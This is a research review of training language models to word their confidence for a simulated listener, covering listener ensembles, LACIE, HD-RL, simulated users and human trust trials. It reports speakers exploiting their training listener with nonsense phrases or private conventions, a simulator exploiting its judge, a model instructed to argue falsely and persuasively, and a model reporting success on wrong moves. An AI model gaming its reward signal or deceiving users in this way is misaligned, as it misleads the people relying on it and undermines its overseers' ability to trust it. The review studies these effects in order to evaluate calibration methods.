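Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with an *ensemble*, a group of up to 30 listeners with different training examples and different random starting weights. The reward became the logarithm of the listeners' average probability. With $n$ listeners, where $p_j$ is the probability that listener $j$ gives to the right image, it is

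$$R=\log\frac{p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_n}{n}$$

Suppose a nonsense phrase leads one listener to assign the right image a probability of 0.98, while two others assign it 0.01 each. With the first listener alone, the phrase's reward is −0.02. With all three, the average probability is 0.33 and the reward falls to −1.10. If "red circle" leads all three to assign the right image 0.95, its reward is −0.05 in both cases. The nonsense phrase therefore gets a higher reward than "red circle" only when the model is trained against the first listener alone.

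As the ensemble grew to 30 listeners, the gap between training listeners and new listeners closed, and the share of ordinary words rose from 1% to 48%. Randomly switching off parts of one network, which imitates an ensemble with less compute, didn't help because the listener remained overconfident. An ensemble works only if its members disagree about unfamiliar phrases. Language models trained on similar text may misread phrases in the same way, so an ensemble of them could offer less protection than these results suggest.

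A listener that learns alongside the speaker is even easier to exploit. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used pairs of cartoon scenes, so a listener who guessed would be right 50% of the time. A speaker and listener that learned together from scratch succeeded 98% of the time, but people who read the same messages did no better than guessing.

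The problem also arose in a version where the speaker's English was good, because it could only choose among captions that people had written for the scene. When training also adjusted how both networks processed the images, the listener succeeded 96% of the time and people 88%. In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener still picked the right one. The two networks had developed a private convention, which Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift.

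They also trained speakers against a fixed listener that had learned from informative human captions. The table compares its success with people's.

| How the speaker learned | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner with no listener training | 73–77% | 77–78% |
| Captioner adjusted to earn the reward | 81% | 75% |
| Captioner trained on the reward and captions together | 80% | 68% |
| Choosing among the captioner's sentences | 93% | 86% |
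| Same, with its own model of the listener | 88% | 87% |

The fixed listener did one to 12 points better than people with every speaker trained against it. It also did better with the changed captioners than with the original, but people did not. The last two speakers left the captioner unchanged and chose among 20 of its sentences, which gave them fewer ways to exploit the listener.

Listener-aware training is unlikely to produce gibberish. Language models already write fluent English when it begins, LACIE trains on stored responses, and linguistic calibration penalises text that the original speaker would seldom have written. A private convention like "Mike has a hat" is a more realistic risk, since a phrase can remain fluent and true while the training listener infers more certainty from it than people do.

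### What the training listeners know

Neither LACIE nor linguistic calibration uses a listener trained directly on people's reactions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead fit their listener to recorded human choices. Their method, HD-RL, trains a model to write hints that help people tell AI-written text from human writing.

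| | LACIE | Linguistic calibration | HD-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the listener reads** | the response, with the answer hidden | the question and the full paragraph | the text in question and the hints |
| **Use of prior knowledge** | its prompt says to ignore it | imitates Claude, whose prompt said to ignore it | whatever helps to predict people's choices |
| **Output** | accept or reject | a probability for each possible answer | the probability that a person will say "AI" |
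| **Human data used to build it** | none | none | 21,263 decisions |

The first two listeners stand in for a reader who knows nothing about the subject, which makes the training more demanding. If a listener could already answer 80% of the questions correctly, it would reject wrong answers to those questions however confident they sounded. Training would then give the speaker an incentive to hedge only on the other 20%.

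But an ignorant listener also lacks abilities that people have. Because LACIE hides the answer, its listener can't detect when a supporting detail contradicts that answer. The surrogate reader in linguistic calibration sees the answer but imitates a model that treated the text as true. A speaker that writes "75%" will usually induce a probability near 0.75 in such a reader, whether or not people would believe the number.

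### A listener fitted to human decisions

Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 English Reddit posts of 50–250 words, all published before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one from the summary, so half of the 4,520 texts were AI-written. For the 60% of texts used to build the listener, three leading models then wrote short lists of hints. The models had to begin every hint with "Look for", as in "Look for em dashes", and could not state who had written the text. The researchers kept the two least similar lists for each text.

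Over four months, 2,452 unpaid visitors to a public research website used these hints to make 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts. They were right 51.3% of the time overall, but 61.2% of the time on human-written texts and 41.2% on AI-written ones. The hints may have contributed to this imbalance, because they were often about informal, human-sounding features, even in AI-written texts.

To build the listener, the researchers ran each text and its hints through Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and extracted the 5,120 numbers that represent them in its last layer. They trained five small networks to predict from these numbers how likely a person was to answer "AI", then averaged the networks' predictions. On held-out texts, this simulated listener was 71.0% accurate. A version given only the text reached 60.8%, so the full version had learned something about how hints affect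 people.

The researchers compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the accuracy of always predicting the majority's choice for each pair of text and hints. That ceiling is too high because each pair had only 3.9 decisions on average, and the researchers worked out the majority from the same decisions it was used to predict. With four decisions per pair, the calculation would have given about 69% even if every participant had tossed a coin. By the same arithmetic, 72.9% implies that no model could predict more than about 67% of new individual decisions from the text and hints.

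The simulator's reported accuracy is higher than that, possibly because the paper's formula counts a single decision per pair, which may be the majority choice. If so, the score could overstate how well the simulator predicts individual people.

The reward depends on $q$, the simulator's probability that a person who sees the hints will decide correctly:

$$r=\max\{1+\log q,\,-5\}$$

The speaker, also Qwen 3.6, wrote eight lists of hints for each text in a further set. Training made it more likely to write lists with above-average rewards and penalized long hints and large departures from the original model.

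The log reward doesn't quite match the researchers' goal of accurate decisions. Suppose the speaker can tell that a text has an 80% chance of being AI-written. As in the earlier induced-confidence calculation, the average log reward is highest when 80% of people say "AI". People would then be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the hints led everyone to say "AI", they would be right 80% of the time. Shu and colleagues suggest comparing their reward with one that targets expected accuracy directly.

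The final trial included 693 people from the same population, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 new texts. Each person saw hints from one of four trained versions of Qwen 3.6. The table gives estimated accuracy, adjusted for text difficulty and differences between participants.

| Source of the speaker's reward | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to people's decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
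| Simulator fitted to Qwen's decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Whether Qwen's own verdict was right | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen's preference between two lists of hints | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The 95% confidence interval is 60.4–66.8% for HD-RL and 50.9–59.2% for the simulator fitted to Qwen's decisions. HD-RL's lead over each alternative is statistically significant.

The second row is the most informative comparison because the only change was who made the 21,263 decisions. When the researchers prompted Qwen to act as a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than people. The resulting simulator predicted Qwen's choices very well, with a log loss of 0.13 compared with 0.50 for the human simulator, but it led to less helpful hints. Shu and colleagues suspect that Qwen could already recognise AI-written text. If so, its decisions would be weak evidence of which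 hints help someone who can't.

No group in the trial saw the texts without hints, so the trial can't show how much HD-RL's hints help compared with no hints. The groups also differed in size, with 230 people in the group for HD-RL, 136 for Qwen's decisions, 119 for Qwen's verdict and 208 for Qwen's preference. An even random split would almost never be this unequal, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It would be harmless if the website deliberately sent more people to some groups, but not if many people in certain groups left before their first decision.

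The hints never state whether a person or an AI wrote the text, but their wording can suggest an answer. For an AI-written post about a student project, HD-RL's hints mentioned "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals", while the other versions mentioned vulnerability and conversational language. In the original data, people identified 65.3% of AI-written texts when the hints used words associated with AI, but only 37.3% when the words suggested a human author. Participants may therefore have followed the slant of the hints more than they examined the text. The trial also didn't record how confident participants were in their decisions, so it doesn't show whether they knew which answers to doubt.

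### Turning hedges into numbers

HD-RL's human data covers a single task. Ratings of hedging phrases could serve many tasks, because phrases like "probably" appear in answers on any subject. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four commercial models write statements at five levels of confidence, then paid online workers to rate how confident 10,000 of these statements sounded on a scale from 0 to 100.

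A small model trained on some of the ratings predicted the average rating of new statements with a mean squared error of 50.68, or about seven points on the scale. GPT-5, given a direct prompt, had an error of 183.23, or about 14 points. The small model took 1.3 seconds to rate a set of answers that took GPT-5 over 11 minutes, so it is fast enough to supply a reward during reinforcement learning.

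Its accuracy is partly due to the researchers keeping only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each confidence level, which left 12,762 of 50,000. Real readers disagree much more than these filtered ratings suggest. Tao and colleagues note that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

A listener that predicts only the average reading can't represent this disagreement. If half of readers take a hedge to mean 30% and half take it to mean 70%, the listener predicts 50%. For a claim that is right half the time, that prediction earns an average log reward of −0.69, the best possible value, although the readers' own forecasts would average −0.78. Writing "50%" would probably produce more agreement among readers, but the speaker gets no extra reward for it. Tao and colleagues suggest predicting the whole range of readings instead.

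### Do simulated users predict real ones?

Prompting a language model to play the reader, as LACIE does, needs no human data. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested how closely such models match people. The human figures come from an earlier study in which 50 people saw only the opening of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table shows how often people and models relied on the answer, averaged over five subject areas.

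| Reader | Strong wording | Moderate wording | Weak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 54.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral Small | 42.9% | 33.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.1% | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9% | 14.5% | 1.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93.4% | 93.3% | 77.0% |

Mistral Small came closest, but its rates for each subject and type of wording differed from people's by an average of 22.5 points. Qwen2.5-72B was off by 30.9 points, more than the 27.2 points it would have been off by if it had predicted people's overall average of 50% every time. Giving the models different personalities didn't reliably help. It nearly halved Phi's average error but made Phi's differences between subjects less realistic.

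Some models were much better at ranking the wordings than at predicting how often people would rely on them. Qwen2.5-72B's rates, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's. A log reward uses the size of each probability, so it would pass the listener's errors on to the speaker. LACIE mainly needs its listener to rank responses by how convincing they sound, because it sets the acceptance threshold at the median. But Mistral-7B, a later, instruction-tuned version of LACIE's listener, had a rank correlation of only 0.61.

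Wang and Hu tested no frontier models and had to reconstruct which wording went with which question. They also acknowledge that AI agents helped substantially with the experiments and the writing, which is a reason to wait for a replication.

Larger studies of other tasks also find that simulated users match real people poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who asked AI agents to complete tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than people did, and more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents succeeded less often with simulated users than with US participants on the hardest tasks, and more often on moderately hard ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that 24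 simulators didn't cover the range of real users' behaviour in coding and writing. Combining simulators with complementary strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

Poor realism also affects the models that developers train with these simulators. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance, although its reward had risen during training. The copy trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58%.

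In an automated test, a larger role-playing model gave little improvement, while a larger fitted simulator gave a clear one. These experiments don't test calibration, because the reward was a model's rating of the conversation. But their results and those of HD-RL both favour collecting human data over prompting a bigger model.

A simulator can also sound human without reacting as people do. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write messages that a judge couldn't distinguish from a particular user's. When people saw the model's chat message beside the user's, they picked the model's as the real one 57% of the time. The researchers had limited the reward for seeming more human than the real user, because earlier versions had exploited the judge. But this test doesn't measure which answers the listener believes, which matters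 more for training a speaker than the messages the listener writes.

### Experts and returning readers

HD-RL's simulator predicts how an average visitor will decide, so training against it can't teach the speaker to write differently for an expert. Experts and average visitors could differ a lot on HD-RL's own task. Shu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer whose title describes people who often use ChatGPT for writing as accurate detectors of AI-written text.

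Experts also need to combine an answer with what they already know. Suppose a doctor thinks Condition B is 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. New evidence that would move someone from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the evidence is independent of what the doctor already knows, the doctor's odds become 28 to 3, or about 90%. But the doctor can't tell from a bare "70%" whether it rests on new evidence or on test results the doctor has already seen. A listener with no prior knowledge can just adopt the figure, so training against such a listener gives the speaker little reason to explain where the figure comes from.

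Readers also learn from experience if they can find out when the speaker was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a language model and then revise their answers. The model consistently argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation relied on the model 67% of the time when it argued for right answers and 21% when it argued for wrong ones. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

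Someone who can check answers may learn how often a speaker is right when using a given hedge, even if the speaker uses hedges oddly. Semantic drift is more dangerous in areas where readers rarely find out whether an answer was right.

A simulated listener could also learn during training, but if it learns only from the speaker, the two may develop private conventions, as they did in the cartoon game. Updating the listener with people's reactions to the speaker's latest answers would reduce this risk. Shu and colleagues trained their simulator on people's reactions to hints from other models, before HD-RL had produced any. In their trial, they have since recorded 2,488 decisions made with HD-RL's hints. They could now compare the simulator's predictions with these decisions, refit it where it was wrong and train the speaker again.

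## Do people place their trust better?

A speaker can inform its simulated listener and still mislead people, so listener-aware training needs tests with human readers. A drop in false acceptances in such a test doesn't by itself show that readers are better at telling when to trust the speaker, because they may just be accepting fewer answers overall. Suppose someone reads 100 answers, half of them right, and accepts 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The speaker then starts hedging everything, and the reader accepts only 60% of each. False acceptances fall from 40 to 30, but false rejections rise from 10 to 20, so the reader still makes 50 good decisions out of 100.

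For trust to improve, the reader has to treat right and wrong answers differently, an ability called *discrimination*. One simple measure is the *acceptance gap*, the share of right answers that a reader accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. In the example, the gap is zero both before and after the hedging. If the reader had still accepted 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, the gap would be 40 points and 70 of the 100 decisions would be good.

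### LACIE's trial with people

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the base version of Mistral-7B before and after LACIE training. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions, half of which the original model had answered correctly, and collected one answer per question from each model. Five people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the answers. The annotators had to pass a short qualifying test, and the researchers removed anyone who later failed an attention check.

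The instructions described the task as a trivia game in which a teammate supplied the answers. Annotators accepted or rejected each answer without looking it up and reported whether they already knew it. The researchers dropped the questions annotators already knew the answers to, 21 for the untrained speaker and 22 for the LACIE-trained one, because those decisions would not depend on how the answer was worded.

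| | Untrained | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| **Total** | 79 | 78 |
| Share of right answers accepted | 84% | 81% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 76% | 41% |
| **Acceptance gap** | 8 points | 40 points |

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues don't list the wrong answers that annotators rejected, so the fourth row assumes that these make up the rest of each total.

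A general fall in trust doesn't fit these numbers. If the annotators had become 35 points less willing to accept any answer, they would have accepted about 49% of the LACIE speaker's right answers, not 81%. Counting each acceptance as a confidence of 1 and each rejection as 0 gives an AUROC of 0.54 for the untrained speaker and 0.70 for the trained one. The gain for the same two speakers was slightly larger with the simulated listener. The gain with people is similar to what Steyvers and colleagues found when they matched GPT-3.5's wording to its internal confidence.

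The annotators' instructions included a scoring rubric that gave 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, and deducted 1 point for accepting a wrong answer and half a point for rejecting a right one. By this rubric, the annotators scored 6 with the untrained speaker and 33.5 with the trained one.

The rubric rewards caution, so a higher score alone doesn't show that annotators got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Annotators would have scored 23.5 by rejecting every answer from the untrained speaker, almost four times what they scored by reading the answers and deciding, so by this standard the speaker's wording did more harm than good. Rejecting every answer from the LACIE speaker would have scored 22.5, 11 points less than the annotators actually scored, so the trained speaker's wording was worth paying attention to.

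The rubric also conflicts slightly with another instruction. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average scores are

$$\text{accept: } p-(1-p)=2p-1,\qquad \text{reject: } (1-p)-0.5p=1-1.5p$$

Accepting an answer earns more points on average only when it is more than $4/7$, or about 57%, likely to be right. But the researchers told annotators to reject an answer if it was less than 50% likely to be right, which suggests accepting one at 55%. Accepting that answer would earn 0.10 points on average, compared with 0.175 for rejecting it. Few decisions probably fell between 50% and 57%, and the researchers told annotators that their pay didn't depend on the score.

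### How much of LACIE's gain is better wording?

The main uncertainty is how many of the 24 correct rejections were cases where the model declined to answer. LACIE training made Mistral-7B decline to answer about 25% of test questions, up from under 1%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues don't report how many of the 78 items in the human trial were refusals. At that 25% rate there would be about 20, which is more than the increase of 14 in correct rejections, from 10 to 24.

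In the worst case, all 20 refusals count as wrong answers that annotators rejected. The annotators would then have accepted 17 of the 21 wrong answers that the speaker actually gave, or 81%, which is no improvement on the untrained speaker's 76%. At the other extreme, the sample contained no refusals and the whole gain came from wording. Refusals and wording probably both contributed, because the researchers' coding of 100 examples found more hedging on wrong answers as well as more refusals. A refusal keeps people from accepting a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that they can interpret the speaker's confidence.

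The sample is also small. If every decision counts as independent, the 35-point fall in the acceptance of wrong answers has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The researchers call this fall significant at p < 0.05 (the table's caption has p < 0.5, presumably a misprint). They also conclude that training didn't make people reject more right answers. But with only 37 right answers per speaker, the 3-point fall in acceptance has a margin of error of 17 points, so the trial can't rule out a fall of up to 20 points, about the size of the simulated listener's fall in recall.

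These margins are probably too narrow, because only five people made the decisions, compared with 693 in HD-RL's trial. Different annotators judged the two speakers, so differences between the annotators could look like an effect of training. A stricter group would also have rejected more right answers, which mostly didn't happen. But a group that was better at noticing hedges, or that half-remembered more of the answers, could have produced the same pattern as better wording.

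The trial had no third group that saw answers from a speaker trained only for correctness. With the simulated listener, that training raised AUROC only slightly, so it probably can't explain a gain as large as LACIE's. But only a human comparison could show how much people gain from including a listener in training. The annotators also rated their confidence in each decision, and publishing those ratings would show whether their confidence also tracked whether the answers were correct.

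Excluding known answers makes the trial closer to ordinary use, since people mostly ask about things they don't know, but it also means the results don't apply to experts. The annotators believed they were judging a teammate, and Mayn and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may miss some confidence cues in an answer they know is from a model. The trial also covered only trivia and one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

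### Can people read the percentages?

Band and colleagues asked people for probabilities instead of decisions. Participants read paragraphs that Llama 2 7B had written about TriviaQA topics, then forecast the answers to related questions. Accuracy here means how often the answer a participant thought most likely was right.

| Speaker's training | Accuracy, human readers | ECE, human readers (95% interval) | ECE, Claude as reader |
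|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 (0.374–0.434) | 0.367 |
| Summaries only | 57.4% | 0.163 (0.135–0.192) | 0.166 |
| Summaries and reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.116 (0.091–0.145) | 0.108 |

The widths of the accuracy intervals imply about 1,000 forecasts per speaker, so these estimates are far more precise than LACIE's. The results are close to those with Claude, even though the training never used human forecasts. Reinforcement learning reduced people's ECE by 29% compared with the summaries alone, slightly less than it reduced Claude's.

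As with the simulated reader, the ECE in the first row is calculated by assigning full confidence to everything the factual model wrote, so the last two rows are a better test.

Band and colleagues' plots also show that the human readers could tell stronger answers from weaker ones. The readers' forecasts ranged widely, and the answers they rated as more probable were right more often, so they didn't reach this low ECE by giving every answer the same probability.

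But the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. When the trained model gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance of being the book with the apple barrel, a reader who follows the instruction will forecast about 75%. Without the instruction, someone who remembers the scene would go much higher, and someone who distrusts percentages from a chatbot might go lower. The test therefore shows that people can find the speaker's probabilities in a paragraph and combine them into a forecast, but not how far they would believe those probabilities when making their own decisions.

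The instruction to ignore prior knowledge makes sense for checking the training, because the surrogate reader ignored it too. But it removes a source of error that matters in practice, and it makes people more likely to agree with Claude. LACIE's annotators were freer to react as they liked, so their decisions were more natural, but there were fewer than 80 per speaker, compared with about 1,000 forecasts per speaker in the trial that used the instruction.

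### Does it matter where the hedges go?

Training a speaker changes many things at once, including which questions it answers and how much detail it adds. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) kept the model's choices fixed and changed only what people learned about them. The study shows how much the placement of hedges matters, though it didn't involve training a model on a listener.

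The researchers used recordings of a puzzle game. A person saw a target pattern of four pieces and told GPT-4.1 which to place. The model chose from 24 pieces that the person couldn't see. If the person asked for "the pink spiral piece" and there were two, the model might place the wrong one and report success.

The study had 210 participants in the United Kingdom, who took the instructor's point of view. They read each recorded conversation up to one of the model's moves and estimated the chance that it had picked the right piece. They then chose whether to proceed (counted as acceptance), have the move undone, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions of the messages, with 41–43 people per version. The model had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

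| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Acceptance gap (points) | Average estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 77.6% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 67.3% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 56.1% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 | 61.5% |
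| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 | 53.7% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A precise description helped because people could check it against the target pattern. The description didn't make the model sound less sure, since participants rated the model's apparent confidence at about 86 out of 100 either way. A trivia answer seldom gives someone who doesn't know the subject anything to check, and added detail can even mislead them.

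For the third version, the researchers used their knowledge of the right piece to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. This reduced acceptance of wrong moves by a further 21 points (p = .049) and widened the acceptance gap by 16 points. People did about as well as those who could see the board. The difference between their probability estimates for right and wrong moves grew by 11 points, but this change wasn't statistically significant. They still overestimated the model by about 20 points on average.

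A real speaker can't place hedges this way without being told which of its answers are wrong. For the fourth version, the researchers separately asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the probability of each of the 24 pieces. They added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread, as measured by entropy, and set the threshold so that hedges would be about as common as errors.

This rule hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. But 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have worked nearly as well. Across the larger set of recordings, the model's stated probabilities separated right moves from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65. On the harder moves in the human study, the AUROC was 0.5, which is no better than chance.

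Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Compared with the description alone, the hedges reduced acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. On the right moves that the rule hedged by mistake, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. However, none of the differences in acceptance or discrimination between the versions with and without these hedges was statistically significant. The evidence is clearer that the rule's hedges did much worse than well-placed ones. Their acceptance gap was 27 points smaller, although the hedges were worded the same and participants thought the model sounded about equally unsure in both versions.

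The signal was weak partly because the model could be confident and wrong. When the researchers added several look-alikes to the available pieces, the model's error rate rose but the spread of its probabilities barely changed. It often gave a look-alike nearly as much probability as it had given the right piece. A rule based on uncertainty would miss these errors. It could also miss errors in question answering when a model is confident in a common misconception.

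The effect of hedge placement is easy to calculate. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance by $d$ points whether or not the answer is right, and that answers without hedges are unaffected. If the speaker hedges a share $h_w$ of its wrong answers and $h_r$ of its right ones, then

$$\text{change in acceptance gap}=d\,(h_w-h_r)$$

When Poelitz and colleagues applied a similar rule to GPT-5.5 on ordinary turns, with the threshold at its median entropy, it flagged 68% of wrong moves and 41% of right ones. If each hedge lowered acceptance by 30 points, people would accept 20 points fewer of the wrong moves and 12 points fewer of the right ones, so the gap in acceptance between right and wrong moves would grow by 8 points. For GPT-4.1, the rule flagged 57% and 46%, and the gap would grow by only 3 points. Most of the effect would be lower trust in right and wrong moves alike. Models can often separate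 right from wrong factual answers better than GPT-4.1 could separate right from wrong moves in this game, so hedges could help more on trivia.

The formula leaves out what people infer from a missing hedge, which should raise their confidence under the RSA model. When hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, participants accepted slightly more of the unhedged wrong moves, 62% compared with 56%. But with well-placed hedges, acceptance fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because doubt about some moves made participants more careful about the rest. The researchers didn't design the study to test these smaller comparisons, so it doesn't show which reaction is more common.

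The participants were also judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences. In a real game, asking for an explanation takes time but may lead to the right piece, whereas rejecting a trivia answer leaves the reader with no answer. People may be quicker to reject or question a move when doing so has no consequences for them.

### When hedging lowers reliance but not errors

Kim and colleagues' 2024 study of hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." shows why researchers need to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Two later papers describe its findings differently. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that first-person hedges reduced overreliance on the model's answers. Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

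Both descriptions would fit the reader in the opening example, who accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. If people's accuracy rose, the hedges either helped them choose which answers to accept or sent them to a better source. If it didn't, they may just have become more suspicious. The two accounts disagree on whether accuracy rose, so Kim and colleagues' result only weakly supports either view until one compares the accuracy figures.

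Readers who can tell right answers from wrong ones may still not reach better final answers, because that also depends on what they can do after rejecting an answer. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow an AI's advice when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had the same problem with multiple-choice questions. LACIE's annotators could score a point just by rejecting a wrong answer, so the trial didn't test whether they would have found the right one.

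### Do people notice when a speaker is unreliable?

Badly worded answers would do less damage if people could learn from experience which speakers to trust. Jones and colleagues tested whether people can do this in conversations where the researchers controlled the model's track record. In their first two experiments, 251 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make false claims, so it was deliberately misleading whenever that answer was wrong.

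Over the first four discussions, the model was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. The fifth discussion was about a question the student had been very unsure of. In that discussion, the model always argued against the student's first answer and was right about half the time. The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer to that last question. In the first experiment, the expected rate of switching by chance was about 40%.

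| Model's record on the first four questions | Students saw the correct answers | Students didn't see the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no difference to how much students relied on it. With feedback, students relied less on the model that had been wrong, but most still followed it after four errors in a row. The conversations also made students more confident without making them more accurate. In the experiment with feedback, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

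Students could sometimes detect a bad argument when they knew more about the subject. The first discussion was about a question they had been confident on, and the model did not yet have a track record. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of students if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the last question, where they were unsure, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. People who ask a model about something unfamiliar are closer to this second situation, and so were LACIE's annotators once the researchers had removed the answers the annotators knew. People in this situation have to depend on the model to signal its uncertainty.

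People's reported trust can also differ from their behavior. Among students who received no feedback, those with the always-wrong model reported more model mistakes than those with the always-right model (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed the model just as often. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that they had partly adjusted to its errors.

In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was one that the student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Some students then had a conversation in which the model gave reasons for the wrong answer, and others saw only a message saying that the wrong answer was correct. The conversations persuaded 42% of students to give up their right answer, and the message alone persuaded 17%. In a fourth experiment, students followed advice from language models 83% of the time and advice from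 other people 65% of the time.

Among students in the third experiment who had conversations and received feedback, 67% accepted the wrong answer after a model had been right four times, and 21% after it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the model's record again made no clear difference. Feedback therefore protected students from a model with a bad record, but a good record made them easier to mislead. It was reasonable for them to trust a model that had been right four times, but they couldn't tell from its record or its wording that the fifth answer was wrong.

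## Why do these models abstain more, and is that a gain?

Readers who can't tell a speaker's wrong answers from its right ones would be better off if it declined the questions it would get wrong. LACIE-trained speakers decline more questions than untrained ones. The table breaks down each speaker's TriviaQA responses, based on figures from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. Wrong answers are the responses not counted in the other two columns.

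| Speaker | No answer, before → after | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.8% → 25.3% | 55% → 45% | 44% → 30% |
| Mistral-7B chat | 13.8% → 29.4% | 43% → 37% | 43% → 34% |
| Llama3-8B base | 13.2% → 35.4% | 49% → 39% | 38% → 26% |
| Llama3-8B chat | 2.9% → 8.5% | 62% → 57% | 35% → 35% |
| Llama3-70B base | 12.9% → 32.8% | 58% → 46% | 29% → 21% |
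| Llama3-70B chat | 2.3% → 4.6% | 74% → 73% | 24% → 22% |

A response counted as an abstention if a follow-up prompt could extract no answer from it. Abstentions were usually statements like "I don't know", but irrelevant text also counted, which may account for some of the 13% abstention rate of the untrained Llama base models. The three base models abstained 9–12% of the time after training on correctness alone, so most of the rise seems to come from training on the listener's response.

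### Where the abstentions come from

None of LACIE's training pairs contained an abstention, so the training never rewarded one directly. The speakers probably generalised from hedging, though nobody has tested this. Many pairs taught them to prefer a doubtful wrong answer to a confident wrong one, and "Maybe Alfred Deakin, but I'm guessing" is close to "I don't know". Researchers could test this explanation by removing those pairs and checking whether the abstentions disappear.

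The speakers may also have had some of this ability already. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o first answered multiple-choice questions without the option to abstain. Its confidence in those answers predicted which questions it declined once it could abstain. If smaller models also tend to decline when their confidence is low, LACIE may only have strengthened that tendency.

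The Llama chat models changed much less. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that the models' developers had trained them to avoid unnecessary refusals, and LACIE's short training may not have overcome that tendency.

### What the abstentions cost

The Mistral-7B base model correctly answered 33.4% of the questions that the trained model declined, and 61.6% of the rest. For every 100 questions, abstaining therefore lost about 8 right answers and avoided about 17 wrong ones. Declining the same number at random would have lost about 14 right answers and avoided about 11 wrong ones.

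One lost answer was to a question about which US number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. The untrained speaker correctly named "Upside Down". The trained speaker said it wasn't familiar with her work and asked for more information about the album.

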